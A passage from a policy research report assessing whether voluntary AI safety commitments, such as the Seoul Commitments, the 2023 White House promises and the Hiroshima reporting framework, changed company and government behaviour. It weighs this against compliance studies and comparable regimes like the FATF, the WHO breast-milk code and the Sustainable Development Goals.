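This instruction is firmer than almost anything governments asked of themselves in the seven texts, but the commitments' risk wording is much less specific. They mention no weapon, type of attack or way of losing control, so each company decides for itself what "severe" and "intolerable" mean. Thresholds should "align with relevant international agreements" that a company's home government has joined, which is one way intergovernmental wording can directly affect company policy. Companies may change their approach later if they explain the change publicly.

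Another paragraph of the commitments repeats promises that companies made at the White House in 2023, including red-teaming, sharing information and protecting unreleased models from theft. Nine of the original 16 signatories had already made those promises, so the paragraph added no new commitments for them.

There was some reason to doubt that the companies would follow through. Four developers had agreed at Bletchley to let governments test their models before release, but Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) relayed a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of them had not yet given the British institute that access.

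### Who published a framework

The idea of a safety framework predates the summit and came from a nonprofit. METR, which was called ARC Evals when it worked with the British taskforce, proposed it in 2023, and Anthropic released the first framework that September. In October, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* described much the same approach, in which companies would set risk thresholds in advance, commit to safeguards for each one, and be ready to pause if the safeguards were not in place.

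Three signatories had detailed policies before the Seoul summit, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). Anthropic's and OpenAI's dated from 2023, so the Seoul Commitments cannot have caused them. Google DeepMind published its policy only days before the summit and may have written it with the commitments in mind. Only policies published after the summit can be good evidence that the commitments had an effect.

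METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, had 11 entries in mid-March 2025, a month after the deadline. Ten came from the original 16 signatories, including a draft from xAI. Nvidia later published a framework and xAI finished its own in August, bringing the total to 12 of the 20 signatories.

The other eight fell short to different degrees. According to METR, IBM summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had published no framework by December 2025. Zhipu (now Z.ai) and Mistral still had no full framework in June 2026, when reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) stopped collecting evidence.

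Seven of the original signatories published their first framework after promising one. Naver published in June 2024, and Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI followed in February 2025, in the days before the Paris summit or as it opened. The Seoul deadline almost certainly determined the February timing, because six companies with different products and home countries are very unlikely to have picked the same fortnight by chance.

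The summit's deadline may only have led the companies to publish their frameworks earlier than they otherwise would have. Three leading competitors already had frameworks, and experts working for the EU were drafting a Code of Practice that would require something similar.

Comparing companies that signed with those that did not gives little evidence that the commitments led companies to publish safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, note that Alibaba and DeepSeek neither signed nor published a framework. The three Chinese companies that did sign, 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu, did not publish one either. In these five cases, a company's home country is a better predictor of whether it published a framework than whether it signed.

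### What the frameworks contain

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the 12 published policies element by element. The table combines its findings on three parts of the Seoul promise with the overall scores that Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI gave the same companies' frameworks.

| Company | First framework | Capability thresholds | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development | SaferAI score |
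|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Before Seoul | Yes | Yes | Yes | 34% |
| OpenAI | Before Seoul | Yes | Yes | Yes | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | Before Seoul | Yes | Yes | Yes | 20% |
| G42 | After | Yes | Yes | Yes | 24% |
| Meta | After | Yes | Yes | Yes | 21% |
| Microsoft | After | Yes | Yes | Yes | 18% |
| Amazon | After | Yes | Yes | No | 18% |
| xAI | After | Yes | Yes | No | 16% |
| Nvidia | After | No | No | Yes | 16% |
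| Magic | After | Yes | No | Yes | 11% |
| Naver | After | No | Yes | No | 10% |
| Cohere | After | No | No | No | 8% |

Only six of the 20 signatories had all three elements, and three of those six had policies before the summit. The Seoul Commitments can therefore account for at most three frameworks that cover the whole promise, those of G42, Meta and Microsoft. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, was harsher, judging in February 2025 that most of the original signatories, including Meta, had failed to meet every part of the promise.

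METR's table shows whether an element is present, while SaferAI's scores also reflect how firmly a company commits to it. Stelling and colleagues used 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework from 0 to 100 per cent on every criterion and gave lower marks for phrases like "we may consider" than for "we will". Two researchers divided the first round of scoring, and two others reviewed the results.

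The median score was 18 per cent. The benchmark is demanding by design, so the differences between companies are more informative than the low scores. The three frameworks that predate Seoul average 29 per cent, and the nine later ones average 16 per cent. The older policies have had more time for revision, but the gap is roughly what Downs and his co-authors would predict, with firmer promises from companies that had acted before any summit asked them to. G42's third-place score needs some caution because SaferAI helped the company write its framework.

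The later companies could have done better using only existing practices. A company that adopted the best one for each criterion would have scored 51 per cent.

Thresholds were central to the Seoul promise, but companies were especially weak at saying how much risk they would accept. All 12 scored below 25 per cent on this, and their thresholds often depended on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. Governments had used similar adjectives in Seoul. According to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, participants in a discussion at the Paris summit said that thresholds were hard to set for new, general-purpose systems with few past incidents. Others replied that the nuclear industry was also new when people began discussing thresholds for it.

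Companies did not always adopt governments' more specific wording in their frameworks either. Ministers meeting in Seoul, including Canada's, had singled out models that might escape oversight by replicating themselves. Cohere, a Canadian company, explicitly left autonomy and self-replication out of its framework, arguing that research on the likelihood of such dangers was still too immature.

Even precise thresholds did not constrain xAI. Its February 2025 draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. Stelling and colleagues report that Grok 4, which xAI released in July, exceeded them in cyber tests. xAI had promised to share evaluation results, but it released the model without a model card, the usual summary of a model's tests and limitations. The final framework, published in August, no longer contained the thresholds. Although they had appeared only in a draft, this outcome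 is the opposite of what the Seoul Commitments were meant to achieve.

### Scoring the White House promises of 2023

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, examines eight older company commitments. It turns them into 30 yes-or-no questions and looks for evidence in what 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two authors scored each answer independently and agreed about three-quarters of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

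The companies' average score was 53 per cent, and scores ranged from 83 per cent for OpenAI to 13 per cent for Apple, which had signed only in July 2024. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, which they had commercial reasons to do anyway. The 92 per cent average for watermarking and tracing AI-made content is misleading, because half the companies did not make audio or image models and so met many of the requirements by default.

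Only OpenAI and Anthropic had published evidence of red-teaming for every danger on the list that later passed through the Hiroshima Code into the EU AI Act. The other 14 companies may have done more in private. Companies had not agreed to publish proof for most of the commitments, so a score of zero does not necessarily mean that a company failed to act.

High scores also do not show that the promises changed what companies did. The seven companies that signed first, in July 2023, averaged 69 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for the eight that signed in September. Both groups had at least 15 months to publish evidence. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing business practices were closer to the promises, which is the same selection objection. They recommend that companies report what they did to meet each promise, so that outsiders can see whether the promises changed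 anything.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

METR's *Published company policies* dates the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy to September 2023 and version 3.0 to February 2026. Version 3.0 dropped the company's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that, under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

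If the Seoul Commitments could hold any company to a promise to stop, Anthropic was a likely candidate. It had published the first framework, received the highest score from SaferAI, and made a similar promise to two governments in Seoul. The Seoul text has no exception for companies with close competitors, but it allows companies to change their approach if they explain why, and it does not appoint anyone to decide whether a change breaks the promise.

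The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors did. The institute had asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the top three companies' numerical scores as 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01. The institute's grades for safety frameworks alone ranged from B− to F.

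These grades are harder to check than SaferAI's because reviewers chose their own weights and their individual marks are confidential. The institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies whose models anyone can download and modify. The finding about pledges is more reliable than the grades because it is based largely on published policies, which anyone can compare.

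A company that pauses alone falls behind competitors that don't. The argument in Downs et al. suggests that a promise to pause would be the first to fail without enforcement. The easier part of the Seoul promise, publishing a document, has lasted better than the part that could make a company lose its lead.

### The Hiroshima reporting framework

In 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 asked the OECD for a way to monitor which organisations were following the Hiroshima Code. The OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process* describes the resulting online form, which has questions on each of the code's 11 actions. Companies use it to describe how they assess risks, report incidents and share information, and anyone can read their answers. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the organisations that advised on its design. After a pilot in mid-2024, the OECD launched the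 form in February 2025.

Twenty-five companies published reports in the first year of the Hiroshima AI reporting framework, according to OECD deputy secretary-general Yasushi Masaki, quoted in the French magazine Alliancy's *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial*. The article calls this a modest result for a project of the leading industrial democracies.

The OECD presented a simpler version of the form in 2026. It has more multiple-choice questions, and the questions differ depending on whether a company develops models, builds applications or uses other companies' AI. Masaki said the changes were meant to encourage smaller businesses to take part. The new form also covers AI agents, which can act on their own in software.

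France made the process a priority when it chaired the G7 in 2026. Clubic (2026) reported that 56 French companies and organisations had joined, from start-ups to large industrial groups. That is more than twice the number of reports published worldwide in the first year, though the 56 have not necessarily published reports themselves. Few of them can be developing the most advanced models, whose dangers the Hiroshima Code describes. A hospital supplier that fills in the form may learn something useful about its own procedures without affecting the risk that an advanced model helps someone build a weapon.

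Masaki interprets the answers as showing that companies are increasingly formalising their risk management, governance and internal controls, although they differ considerably in maturity and approach. He may be right about the trend, but one round of reports cannot show what caused it. A company that created a risk committee in 2022 would give much the same answer as one that created a committee to have something to report.

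The reports are therefore evidence of existing practice, as companies choose to describe it. The OECD expected new reports in September 2026. These would allow some comparison over time, although the questions had changed between the two rounds. The OECD could learn more about the code's effect by asking companies when and why they began each practice.

### Voluntary promises and later laws

Defenders of voluntary commitments can reply that compliance is the wrong measure, because the promises gave companies time to try out safety practices that legislators later made compulsory. The companies that made promises at the White House said they intended to keep them until regulation on the same issues came into force, so they envisaged regulation replacing the promises.

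The laws resemble the promises companies made in Seoul. In 2025, METR compared the companies' policies with California's SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice. SB 53 requires large developers to have a framework that describes how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk. Signatories of the EU code must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their model has not reached, and may proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable. Mistral signed the EU code, so it must give the EU AI Office a framework even though it never published the one it promised in Seoul.

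The Seoul Commitments are partly responsible for this. METR and Anthropic had developed the practice before any government adopted it, so legislators could have copied it without a summit. But in less than nine months, the number of original signatories with a framework rose from three to ten, counting xAI's draft. This must have made it easier for California's legislators to describe publishing frameworks as "an industry best practice". The practice spread because the commitments included an instruction to publish by a deadline. Their wording about risk was too general to have added much.

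Legal enforcement can also give cautious companies a reason to promise less when they write the rules themselves. California can fine a developer for violating its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate compliance framework, which Stelling and colleagues found less comprehensive than its Responsible Scaling Policy. Two months later, Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause from that policy. It could meet a legal duty to publish a framework without keeping its strongest voluntary promise, though the sequence does not show that the law caused it to drop the pledge.

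### The White House accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), described its main elements as internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

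All six companies had signed the Seoul Commitments, which also ask companies to assign responsibility for safety and to consider the results of outside evaluations. This similarity is weak evidence that the Commitments influenced American officials, who did not need an AI summit to suggest auditors, internal controls and board committees because these are standard in financial regulation. The Trump administration had also refused to sign the Paris statement and voted against the UN's scientific panel, so it is unlikely to have followed international AI texts.

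The accord addresses a gap in the frameworks that followed Seoul. Seven of the 12 companies that SaferAI assessed scored zero for involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic documented a role similar to that of a chief risk officer. Wang and colleagues had criticised the 2023 White House promises because nobody had the job of monitoring them. Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the new accord.

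## Statistical studies of compliance and policy diffusion

A case history can show how one text influenced one law, but finding out whether governments generally act on nonbinding texts requires comparing many promises or many countries. The largest body of such work comes from the University of Toronto, where research groups have scored how well governments keep promises made at G7 summits since 1996 and at G20 summits since 2008. The groups have also tested whether governments are more likely to keep promises with firmer verbs. These tests provide the most direct statistical evidence on the effect of wording.

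### How the Toronto groups score a promise

The Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026) contains the scoring rules. Analysts first identify the commitments in a summit's documents. A commitment must concern future action, bind the members themselves and be precise enough to measure. It must also use a verb such as "pledge", "commit" or "will", so sentences in which leaders only "welcome" or "note" something don't count. Analysts can't check every commitment, so they choose a set meant to represent the whole summit. In 2025 they chose 20 of the G7's about 150 commitments.

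For each commitment, a member gets +1 for full or nearly full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or the opposite. Analysts average the members' scores, then add 1, divide by 2 and multiply by 100 to get a percentage, so an average of +0.67 becomes 83.5 per cent. A result of 50 per cent can mean that every member partly complied, or that half complied fully and the other half did nothing.

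The scores measure whether governments acted. The Global Governance Program does not require analysts to show "strict causality" between a promise and an action, and it cautions that nobody can assume the promise fully caused the action without tracing the process in detail. A government that had already done everything a summit asked for gets full marks as long as it doesn't reverse those measures. If analysts find no evidence either way, the member gets −1, which gives an advantage to governments that issue many press releases.

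The *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar, 2025) shows how this works for AI. In June 2024 G7 leaders promised to try to make AI a force for inclusion and "equal opportunities in the world of work". To score +1, a member had to take at least four "strong actions" in the following 11 months, such as funding a training programme or working with companies to create jobs. One to three strong actions, or at least four weak ones such as attending a meeting, earned 0. Seven of the eight members (the EU counts as one) scored +1 and France scored 0. The average was 7 ÷ 8 = 0.875, which converts to 94 per cent.

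These scores rest on a generous reading of the evidence. Canada's list includes an investment in the telecoms company Ericsson and the launch of Canada's AI safety institute, which the government had funded in its budget two months before the summit. Britain's list includes the Paris summit statement, which Britain refused to sign, though its many other entries would probably have earned it the same score. The United States also got +1, although President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had a section on supporting workers, halfway through the period. The scoring rules count cancelling relevant policies as acting against the promise.

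Four actions in 11 months is an easy standard for a large government interested in AI to meet, and many countries outside the G7 would probably have met it too. The research groups could check this by scoring a few non-members on the same promise, or by scoring the members for the year before the summit. Similar scores would mean that the promise had little effect.

### AI promises by year

*G7 AI Governance* (Kirton 2025) counts the AI commitments G7 leaders have made since the first in 2018. The table also includes the 2024 score from Rudolph and MacKellar.

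| Summit | Digital commitments | AI commitments | AI commitments scored | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charlevoix, 2018 | 24 | 24 | 1 | 75% |
| Biarritz, 2019 | 22 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| United States, 2020 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Cornwall, 2021 | 11 | 1 | 1 | 94% |
| Elmau, 2022 | 23 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Hiroshima, May 2023 | 54 | 6 | 1 | 100% |
| Apulia, 2024 | 33 | 25 | 1 | 94% |
| Kananaskis, 2025 | Not given | 70, including quantum computing | 0 | – |

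The first four scores average 92 per cent, compared with 78 per cent for G7 promises on all subjects. Kirton concludes that what the leaders promise together, "their governments then do back home". But even with the 2024 score, the average covers five of the 57 AI commitments made by then. A sixth score of 50 per cent would have lowered it by seven percentage points.

Hardly any of the scored promises concern the dangers of AI. The 2018 promise was to promote retraining for people whose jobs are changing, the 2019 promise was to keep sharing AI research and good practice, and the 2021 promise was to rally partners around a "human centric" approach to AI before a meeting in Paris. The 2023 score covers one of six commitments that leaders made in May, five months before the Hiroshima Code was issued. No score in the table therefore measures whether governments acted on the dangers the Code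 lists, including weapons, cyberattacks and self-replicating models.

The commitments have also shifted away from risks. Kirton classes 21 of the 24 commitments made at Charlevoix as dealing with risks, broadly defined to include privacy and bias. Only eight of the commitments in the Kananaskis leaders' AI statement dealt with risks, because Canada deliberately moved the emphasis towards the rewards of AI. Future compliance scores could therefore be high because governments like to subsidise the use of AI and would do so without a summit.

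### Firm verbs and meetings of ministers

Too few AI promises have been scored to test the effect of wording on them alone, so any test has to use promises on all subjects. In *AI for Global Governance*, Rapson and Kirton used 5,994 compliance scores for G7 members and 7,940 for G20 members. They fitted a regression to estimate how strongly each feature of a promise is associated with compliance when the other features are held constant. These features included the subject, the host country, economic conditions and the strength of the language.

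They single out two features as the most likely causes of compliance. A meeting of ministers on the same subject in the year of the summit may help officials exchange information and coordinate, and highly binding language may give governments a shared sense of urgency.

| Feature of the promise or summit | Association with compliance, G20 | Association with compliance, G7 |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting of ministers before the summit | +55% | +30% |
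| Meeting of ministers after the summit | +49% | Not reported |
| Highly binding language | +37% | Not reported |
| Subject is digital technology | +19% | +130% |
| Promise covers several years | −37% | Not reported |
| Promise mentions a date | −40% | Not reported |
| Promise mentions money | −55% | Not reported |

These percentages probably refer to odds (the chance of compliance divided by the chance of failure), because G7 members had fully met 62 per cent of their commitments, and a probability of 62 per cent can't rise by 130 per cent.

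The result for binding language fits an earlier study by the same two researchers. They compared eight possible causes of compliance across more than 200 G20 commitments, and the strength of a commitment's verb was the best predictor of compliance. But the finding may not extend to the G7. Rapson and Kirton list several features associated with G7 compliance, and binding language is not among them.

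The meaning of "highly binding" has changed over time. "Will" and "pledge" are treated as firm and "support" and "reaffirm" as weak, but the Global Governance Program gives coders several versions of the rule for other verbs. The simplest method uses the manual's original list of commitment verbs. "Agree" is firm under that method but weak under a list added in 2020. "Promote" is weak under the simplest method but firm under the March 2026 version, which is based on whether members promise to do more than before. A researcher could find a larger or smaller effect by choosing a different version.

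Even with stable coding, the causation could run the other way, from policy plans to wording. Officials negotiating a communiqué are likely to accept "we will" for something their governments have already planned, and to insist on "we support" for something they doubt they can deliver. Downs and his co-authors made this selection argument about treaties. If it applies here, the firm verb reflects an existing intention, and adding it to a promise that governments didn't mean to keep would achieve nothing.

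In the G20 data, promises with a date score worse on compliance, even though the Seoul deadline almost certainly got several companies to publish safety frameworks in the same fortnight. Analysts can easily see when a government misses a date or underpays, whereas a vague promise is hard to break, which probably explains the results for dates and money. The loosest texts therefore tend to get the highest compliance scores. Almost any AI programme, for example, could count towards the Apulia promise on work.

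Together, all the features explain only about 7 per cent of the variation in G7 compliance and 8 per cent for the G20. Rapson and Kirton accept that much of the rest may come from unknown factors or chance. Their more complex forecasting model correctly predicted compliance in 88 per cent of G7 cases and 86 per cent of G20 cases that were not in its training data. The model is useful for spotting promises that governments are likely to neglect, but its accuracy does not show what causes compliance. The evidence is also smaller than the number of scores suggests. Analysts score every member on the same sentence, so thousands of scores represent only hundreds of different wordings.

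### Climate promises as a check

The Global Governance Program lists 29 G20 climate commitments from 2009 to 2018, with the coding and score of each. The 13 with firm verbs average 81 per cent and the 16 with weak verbs average 61 per cent, but individual scores vary widely. The lowest, 13 per cent, was for a commitment that began "We are committed to support", which the coders had classed as firm. A weak commitment to "help overcome institutional and market barriers" scored 95 per cent.

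Comparing promises from the same summit removes some differences in circumstances. Eight of the summits produced both firm and weak climate promises, and the firm ones scored higher at seven. At the 2010 G20 summit in Seoul, the firm promises scored about 39 per cent and the weak ones 68 per cent. There were only two promises of each kind at Seoul, so that reversal could easily be chance, but several of the other comparisons also rest on two or three promises.

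Many of the weakly worded climate promises concern money for poorer countries. "We support" introduced a promise about getting the Green Climate Fund running (40 per cent compliance), and "we reaffirm our support" introduced two on mobilising finance (55 and 63 per cent). Promises involving money tend to have low compliance anyway, so their subject may explain both the cautious verbs and the low scores.

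The latest G7 compliance figures show a gap of about eight percentage points between firm and weak promises made in 2025, once a scoring penalty is removed. The Global Governance Program reports 78 per cent compliance for the firm promises and 35 per cent for the weak ones, but it halves the weak promises' score as a penalty for lack of ambition. Without the penalty, they score about 70 per cent. These are interim scores for 12 firm promises and eight weak ones.

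In most of this material, firm verbs seem to have a small to moderate association with compliance. However, a verb like "will" is part of a text's instruction, and neither the verb coding nor the regression measures how severe a harm the text describes. The Toronto research therefore doesn't show whether governments would keep a promise better if the text called the harm "catastrophic".

### Are national AI strategies converging on the OECD's text?

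Researchers can also look for influence by comparing the AI strategies that governments write for themselves. The broadest comparison so far is *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, August 2026). Faveri and Bhasin searched for strategies from 205 countries and territories and found that 95 had one. After excluding documents that were unavailable or not in English, they had 74 national strategies and three regional ones, from the EU, the African Union and the Nordic-Baltic region. They listed the goals, approaches and principles that recurred in these strategies, then marked which ones each strategy contained.

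| Item | National strategies that include it, out of 74 |
|---|---|
| Support for national AI research | 71 |
| Ethical use of AI | 68 |
| Building national capacity | 61 |
| Becoming a leader in AI | 59 |
| Human rights as a goal | 23 |
| National security as a goal | 15 |

Fewer than 30 strategies encourage public consultation or concentrate on laws and regulation. Faveri and Bhasin call this divergence within convergence, because governments share the broad language of ethics but not the commitments that would put it into practice. They warn that it could amount to "ethics washing".

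Some of these items match the OECD AI Principles, which ask governments to invest in research and build skills, and include principles on transparency and explainability. Explainability also becomes more common in the strategies after 2020, and the OECD adopted its text in 2019. These patterns are consistent with OECD influence, but just as consistent with governments wanting research and skilled workers for their own reasons, and with the influence of the many other ethics guidelines that appeared around the same time.

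The study's design can't separate these explanations. Faveri and Bhasin recorded themes rather than exact phrases, so their data would not show borrowed wording like that linking the Hiroshima Code to the EU AI Act. They did not compare countries that adhere to the OECD Principles with countries that don't. Only eight of the 74 strategies date from 2017 and 2018, which leaves very little baseline for a before-and-after comparison. They acknowledge that the causes of convergence "remain underexplored".

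Their evidence of a trend over time is also weak. They counted how often each item appeared each year without adjusting for the number of strategies published, which ranged from three in 2017 to 18 in 2019. They reasonably explain that percentages would mislead with so few documents in some years, but raw counts rise and fall with the number of strategies, even if governments' views stay the same.

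Some of the national strategies in the regional comparison are older than the regional strategies they are compared with. The African strategies resemble the African Union's most closely, and Faveri and Bhasin suggest that governments with little AI expertise of their own used the regional strategy as a template. But the African Union adopted its strategy in 2024, after several of its members had published theirs, so some of the borrowing may have gone the other way. They also say that Ireland's 2024 strategy mirrors the European Commission's ambitions. The document they use as the EU's regional strategy dates from 2025, although it grew out of a 2018 plan.

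Respect for human rights is among the OECD's central principles, yet it is a goal in fewer than a third of the strategies, which is mild evidence against a strong OECD effect. Governments mostly included items that were easy to adopt or that they already wanted. Faveri and Bhasin leave AI safety frameworks for future versions of their list, so their study does not test whether warnings about catastrophe spread.

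### Contact between governments and pressure from markets

Other fields have older nonbinding texts and better data. In *Environmental Policy Convergence* (2008), Katharina Holzinger, Christoph Knill and Thomas Sommerer studied 24 industrialised countries, mostly European. They recorded each country's policies on 40 environmental matters, such as industrial emission limits, in 1970, 1980, 1990 and 2000. They then measured how much more similar the policies of each pair of countries had become.

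Researchers compared three explanations for why countries' policies became much more alike over 30 years. Two countries might have had to follow the same binding international rules. Their officials might have learned from each other through international organisations to which both belonged ("transnational communication"). Or the countries might have traded heavily and competed over regulation. Binding rules were the main cause, communication also had a considerable effect, and competition seemed to have none.

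This is encouraging for the OECD, which mainly brings officials together to compare policies. Governments copied one another without a legal duty, though binding law had a larger effect than contact. But the study measured shared membership of organisations, not the effect of any particular text. It suggests that the committee meetings behind a declaration could affect policy more than the declaration itself, much as Rapson and Kirton found for meetings of ministers.

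A nonbinding standard can have much more force when banks and investors act on it. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded in 1989, sets nonbinding standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Its members and partner bodies inspect each country's laws, and the FATF publishes a list of countries with serious failings. Banks treat customers from a listed country as risky, which can make it slower and more expensive for companies there to move money abroad.

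Julia Morse tested the effect of this list in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019). She collected data on when countries criminalized terrorist financing in the way the FATF recommends, and compared listed countries with others using survival analysis, which estimates how quickly an event happens. Listed countries changed their laws faster, and the effect was stronger in countries that depended more on international finance.

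The FATF lists countries that lag, so they have more room to improve than the rest, and some might have caught up without being listed. But catching up alone would not produce the link with dependence on finance, which makes that explanation less convincing. In this case, a nonbinding standard with a public list also achieved something that a legal obligation had not. The UN Security Council ordered all states in 2001 to make terrorist financing a crime, and many had still not done so properly nine years later, when the FATF began its current listing procedure.

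### A code to copy and goals to quote

The World Health Organization's code on breast-milk substitutes had no such financial pressure behind it. The World Health Assembly adopted it as a recommendation in May 1981, by 118 votes to 1, with the United States against. It calls on governments to stop companies from advertising infant formula to the public and giving free samples to mothers, and it specifies what labels must include. Its wording is exact enough for a legislature to copy into law almost unchanged.

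The WHO, UNICEF and a network of campaign groups regularly check how closely each country's law follows the code and score it out of 100. In their 2022 report, 144 of the WHO's 194 member states had at least some of the code in law. Only 32 had laws that matched it substantially, scoring 75 or more. Another 41 matched it moderately, 71 had some of its provisions and 50 had none.

These records describe laws and don't estimate what would have happened without the code. But a ban on free samples of formula is too specific for dozens of countries to have thought of it independently, and some governments named the code as their source. The Philippines issued a decree in 1986 to put the code into effect. In 2007 its Supreme Court held that this decree made the code's provisions binding, but that later WHO resolutions on the subject were not binding because no Philippine law had adopted them.

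The code also had persistent supporters. Campaigners began a boycott of Nestlé, the largest manufacturer, in 1977, and their successors still publicise violations by companies. Health ministries had officials assigned to promote breastfeeding. Yet after four decades of monitoring and campaigning, only about one country in six had a law that followed the code closely. Manufacturers lobbied against it, and countries that ignored it faced no trade or financial penalties.

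The Sustainable Development Goals had even wider support but a weaker result. In 2015, all UN member states adopted the 17 goals and their 169 specific targets, on subjects such as poverty, health and the climate. Governments report on their progress voluntarily and choose what to include.

For *Scientific evidence on the political impact of the Sustainable Development Goals* (2022), Frank Biermann and colleagues reviewed more than 3,000 academic studies of the goals published between 2016 and April 2021. They looked for changes in how people talk about development, in laws and policies, and in institutions and budgets. The effects were mostly on language. Governments, companies and cities adopted the vocabulary of the goals, but researchers could rarely attribute new laws or spending to the goals.

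This study synthesized other researchers' work, so it can't estimate the size of the effect, and it covers only about the first third of the goals' 15-year term. Still, it gives a reason not to treat citations as evidence of influence, since officials can quote a goal in every strategy they publish without changing a budget.

### Which of these conditions AI texts have

| | FATF standards | WHO code | Development goals | AI texts |
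|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Inspections by other countries; public list | Regular scoring of national laws | Governments' own reports | Mostly self-reporting; outside scores for some companies |
| Market pressure | Strong, through banks | None on governments; manufacturers opposed it | Little | Little from the texts themselves |
| Exact text | Yes | Yes | Targets, but few prescribed laws | The OECD definition and the Hiroshima list of dangers; otherwise loose |
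| Domestic allies | Finance ministries and regulators | Health ministries and campaigners | Many, but scattered | Strong in California, weak in Japan |
| Main effect | Faster changes in law | Slow, uneven adoption in law | Changes in language | Copied wording, some institutions and published safety frameworks |

AI texts are mostly monitored the way the development goals are. No organisation publishes a list of governments that have failed to act on the Bletchley Declaration or the OECD Principles. The OECD relies on self-reporting by officials and companies. The Toronto scores let readers compare named countries, but no bank or investor acts on them.

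Markets have not enforced nonbinding AI texts either. A country that ignores the OECD Principles can sell AI products and attract investment as before. The EU's AI Act gives companies that want to sell there a strong reason to follow its rules, but it is a binding law.

Some AI texts do meet the condition of exact wording, with results similar to those of the WHO code. Lawmakers copied the OECD definition and the Hiroshima list of dangers because both were ready to use. Outsiders could also check whether companies had published the safety frameworks they promised in Seoul, and more than half of the original signatories had. The Bletchley Declaration, by contrast, contained almost nothing that outsiders could check.

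Domestic allies are harder to measure, though a strict AI law clearly had more organised support in California than in Japan. The history of the breast-milk code suggests that such allies can keep a text in use for decades but need a long time to overcome industry opposition.

The environmental study covered 30 years and the WHO's records cover more than 40, while the Bletchley Declaration is three years old. If AI texts work as slowly as the code on breast-milk substitutes, most of their effect on national law is still to come. Four examples from other fields also can't show which condition is essential, particularly because the FATF met all of them at once.

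The FATF's method would be difficult to apply to AI. Its inspectors can read a country's criminal code and tell whether it outlaws terrorist financing, but governments have not agreed what an adequate law on advanced AI would contain. A similar list would also need a publisher whose judgement governments and investors trust. The UN's scientific panel lacks American support, and the network of AI safety institutes has the technical knowledge but no mandate to grade its members' laws.

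## Experiments on wording and international endorsement

Experiments randomly assign people to read different versions of a message, which avoids the selection problem in comparisons between governments. With enough participants, the groups are alike on average in everything except what they read, so a clear difference in their answers comes from the message. But most participants are ordinary citizens, and researchers usually measure their opinions, which may have little effect on what governments do.

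### When the UN recommends a policy

In *Diffusion through Democracy* (2011), Linos argued that governments copy foreign policies partly because foreign examples and international recommendations win over voters. In her experiment on family policy, Americans changed their views substantially when they learned what the UN recommended or what other countries had chosen.

In a later book, Linos reported experiments on universal health insurance and paid maternity leave. She told some people that Canada had the policy, others that most Western states had it, and others that the UN or American experts recommended it (Goodman 2013, *Linos Book Symposium*). A comparison group heard none of this. *Preferences and Compliance with International Law*, a 2021 review by Chilton and Linos, reports that the UN's recommendation raised support by 24 percentage points for health insurance (2,030 participants)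 and 27 points for paid leave (1,291). The effects of American experts and the example of other rich countries were smaller than the UN's by about ten points or more.

UN recommendations are not binding, so a text can change opinions without legal force. Zaring (2013), in *Linos Book Symposium*, took Linos's findings as a justification for negotiating nonbinding texts on best practice. But Linos varied the endorser and kept the policy the same. Her participants judged a concrete proposal, such as paid leave for new mothers, whereas most of the AI texts recommend nothing that specific. She also didn't vary how strongly she described the harm of going without the policy, so her results don't show whether the wording of risks affects opinions.

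Researchers also disagree about why endorsements work. Linos thinks voters use them as information about whether a politician's proposal is sensible. Goodman replies that, if so, people who know little about a subject should respond more than people who know a lot. The two groups did not differ significantly in their response to the UN's recommendation on either policy. When Linos told people that most Western states had paid leave, support rose by 30 per cent among the poorly informed and 16 per cent among the well informed, but Goodman points out that even the second figure is large. He suspects that many people simply want to conform. If he is right, the number and standing of a text's signatories should matter more to the public than its description of the danger.

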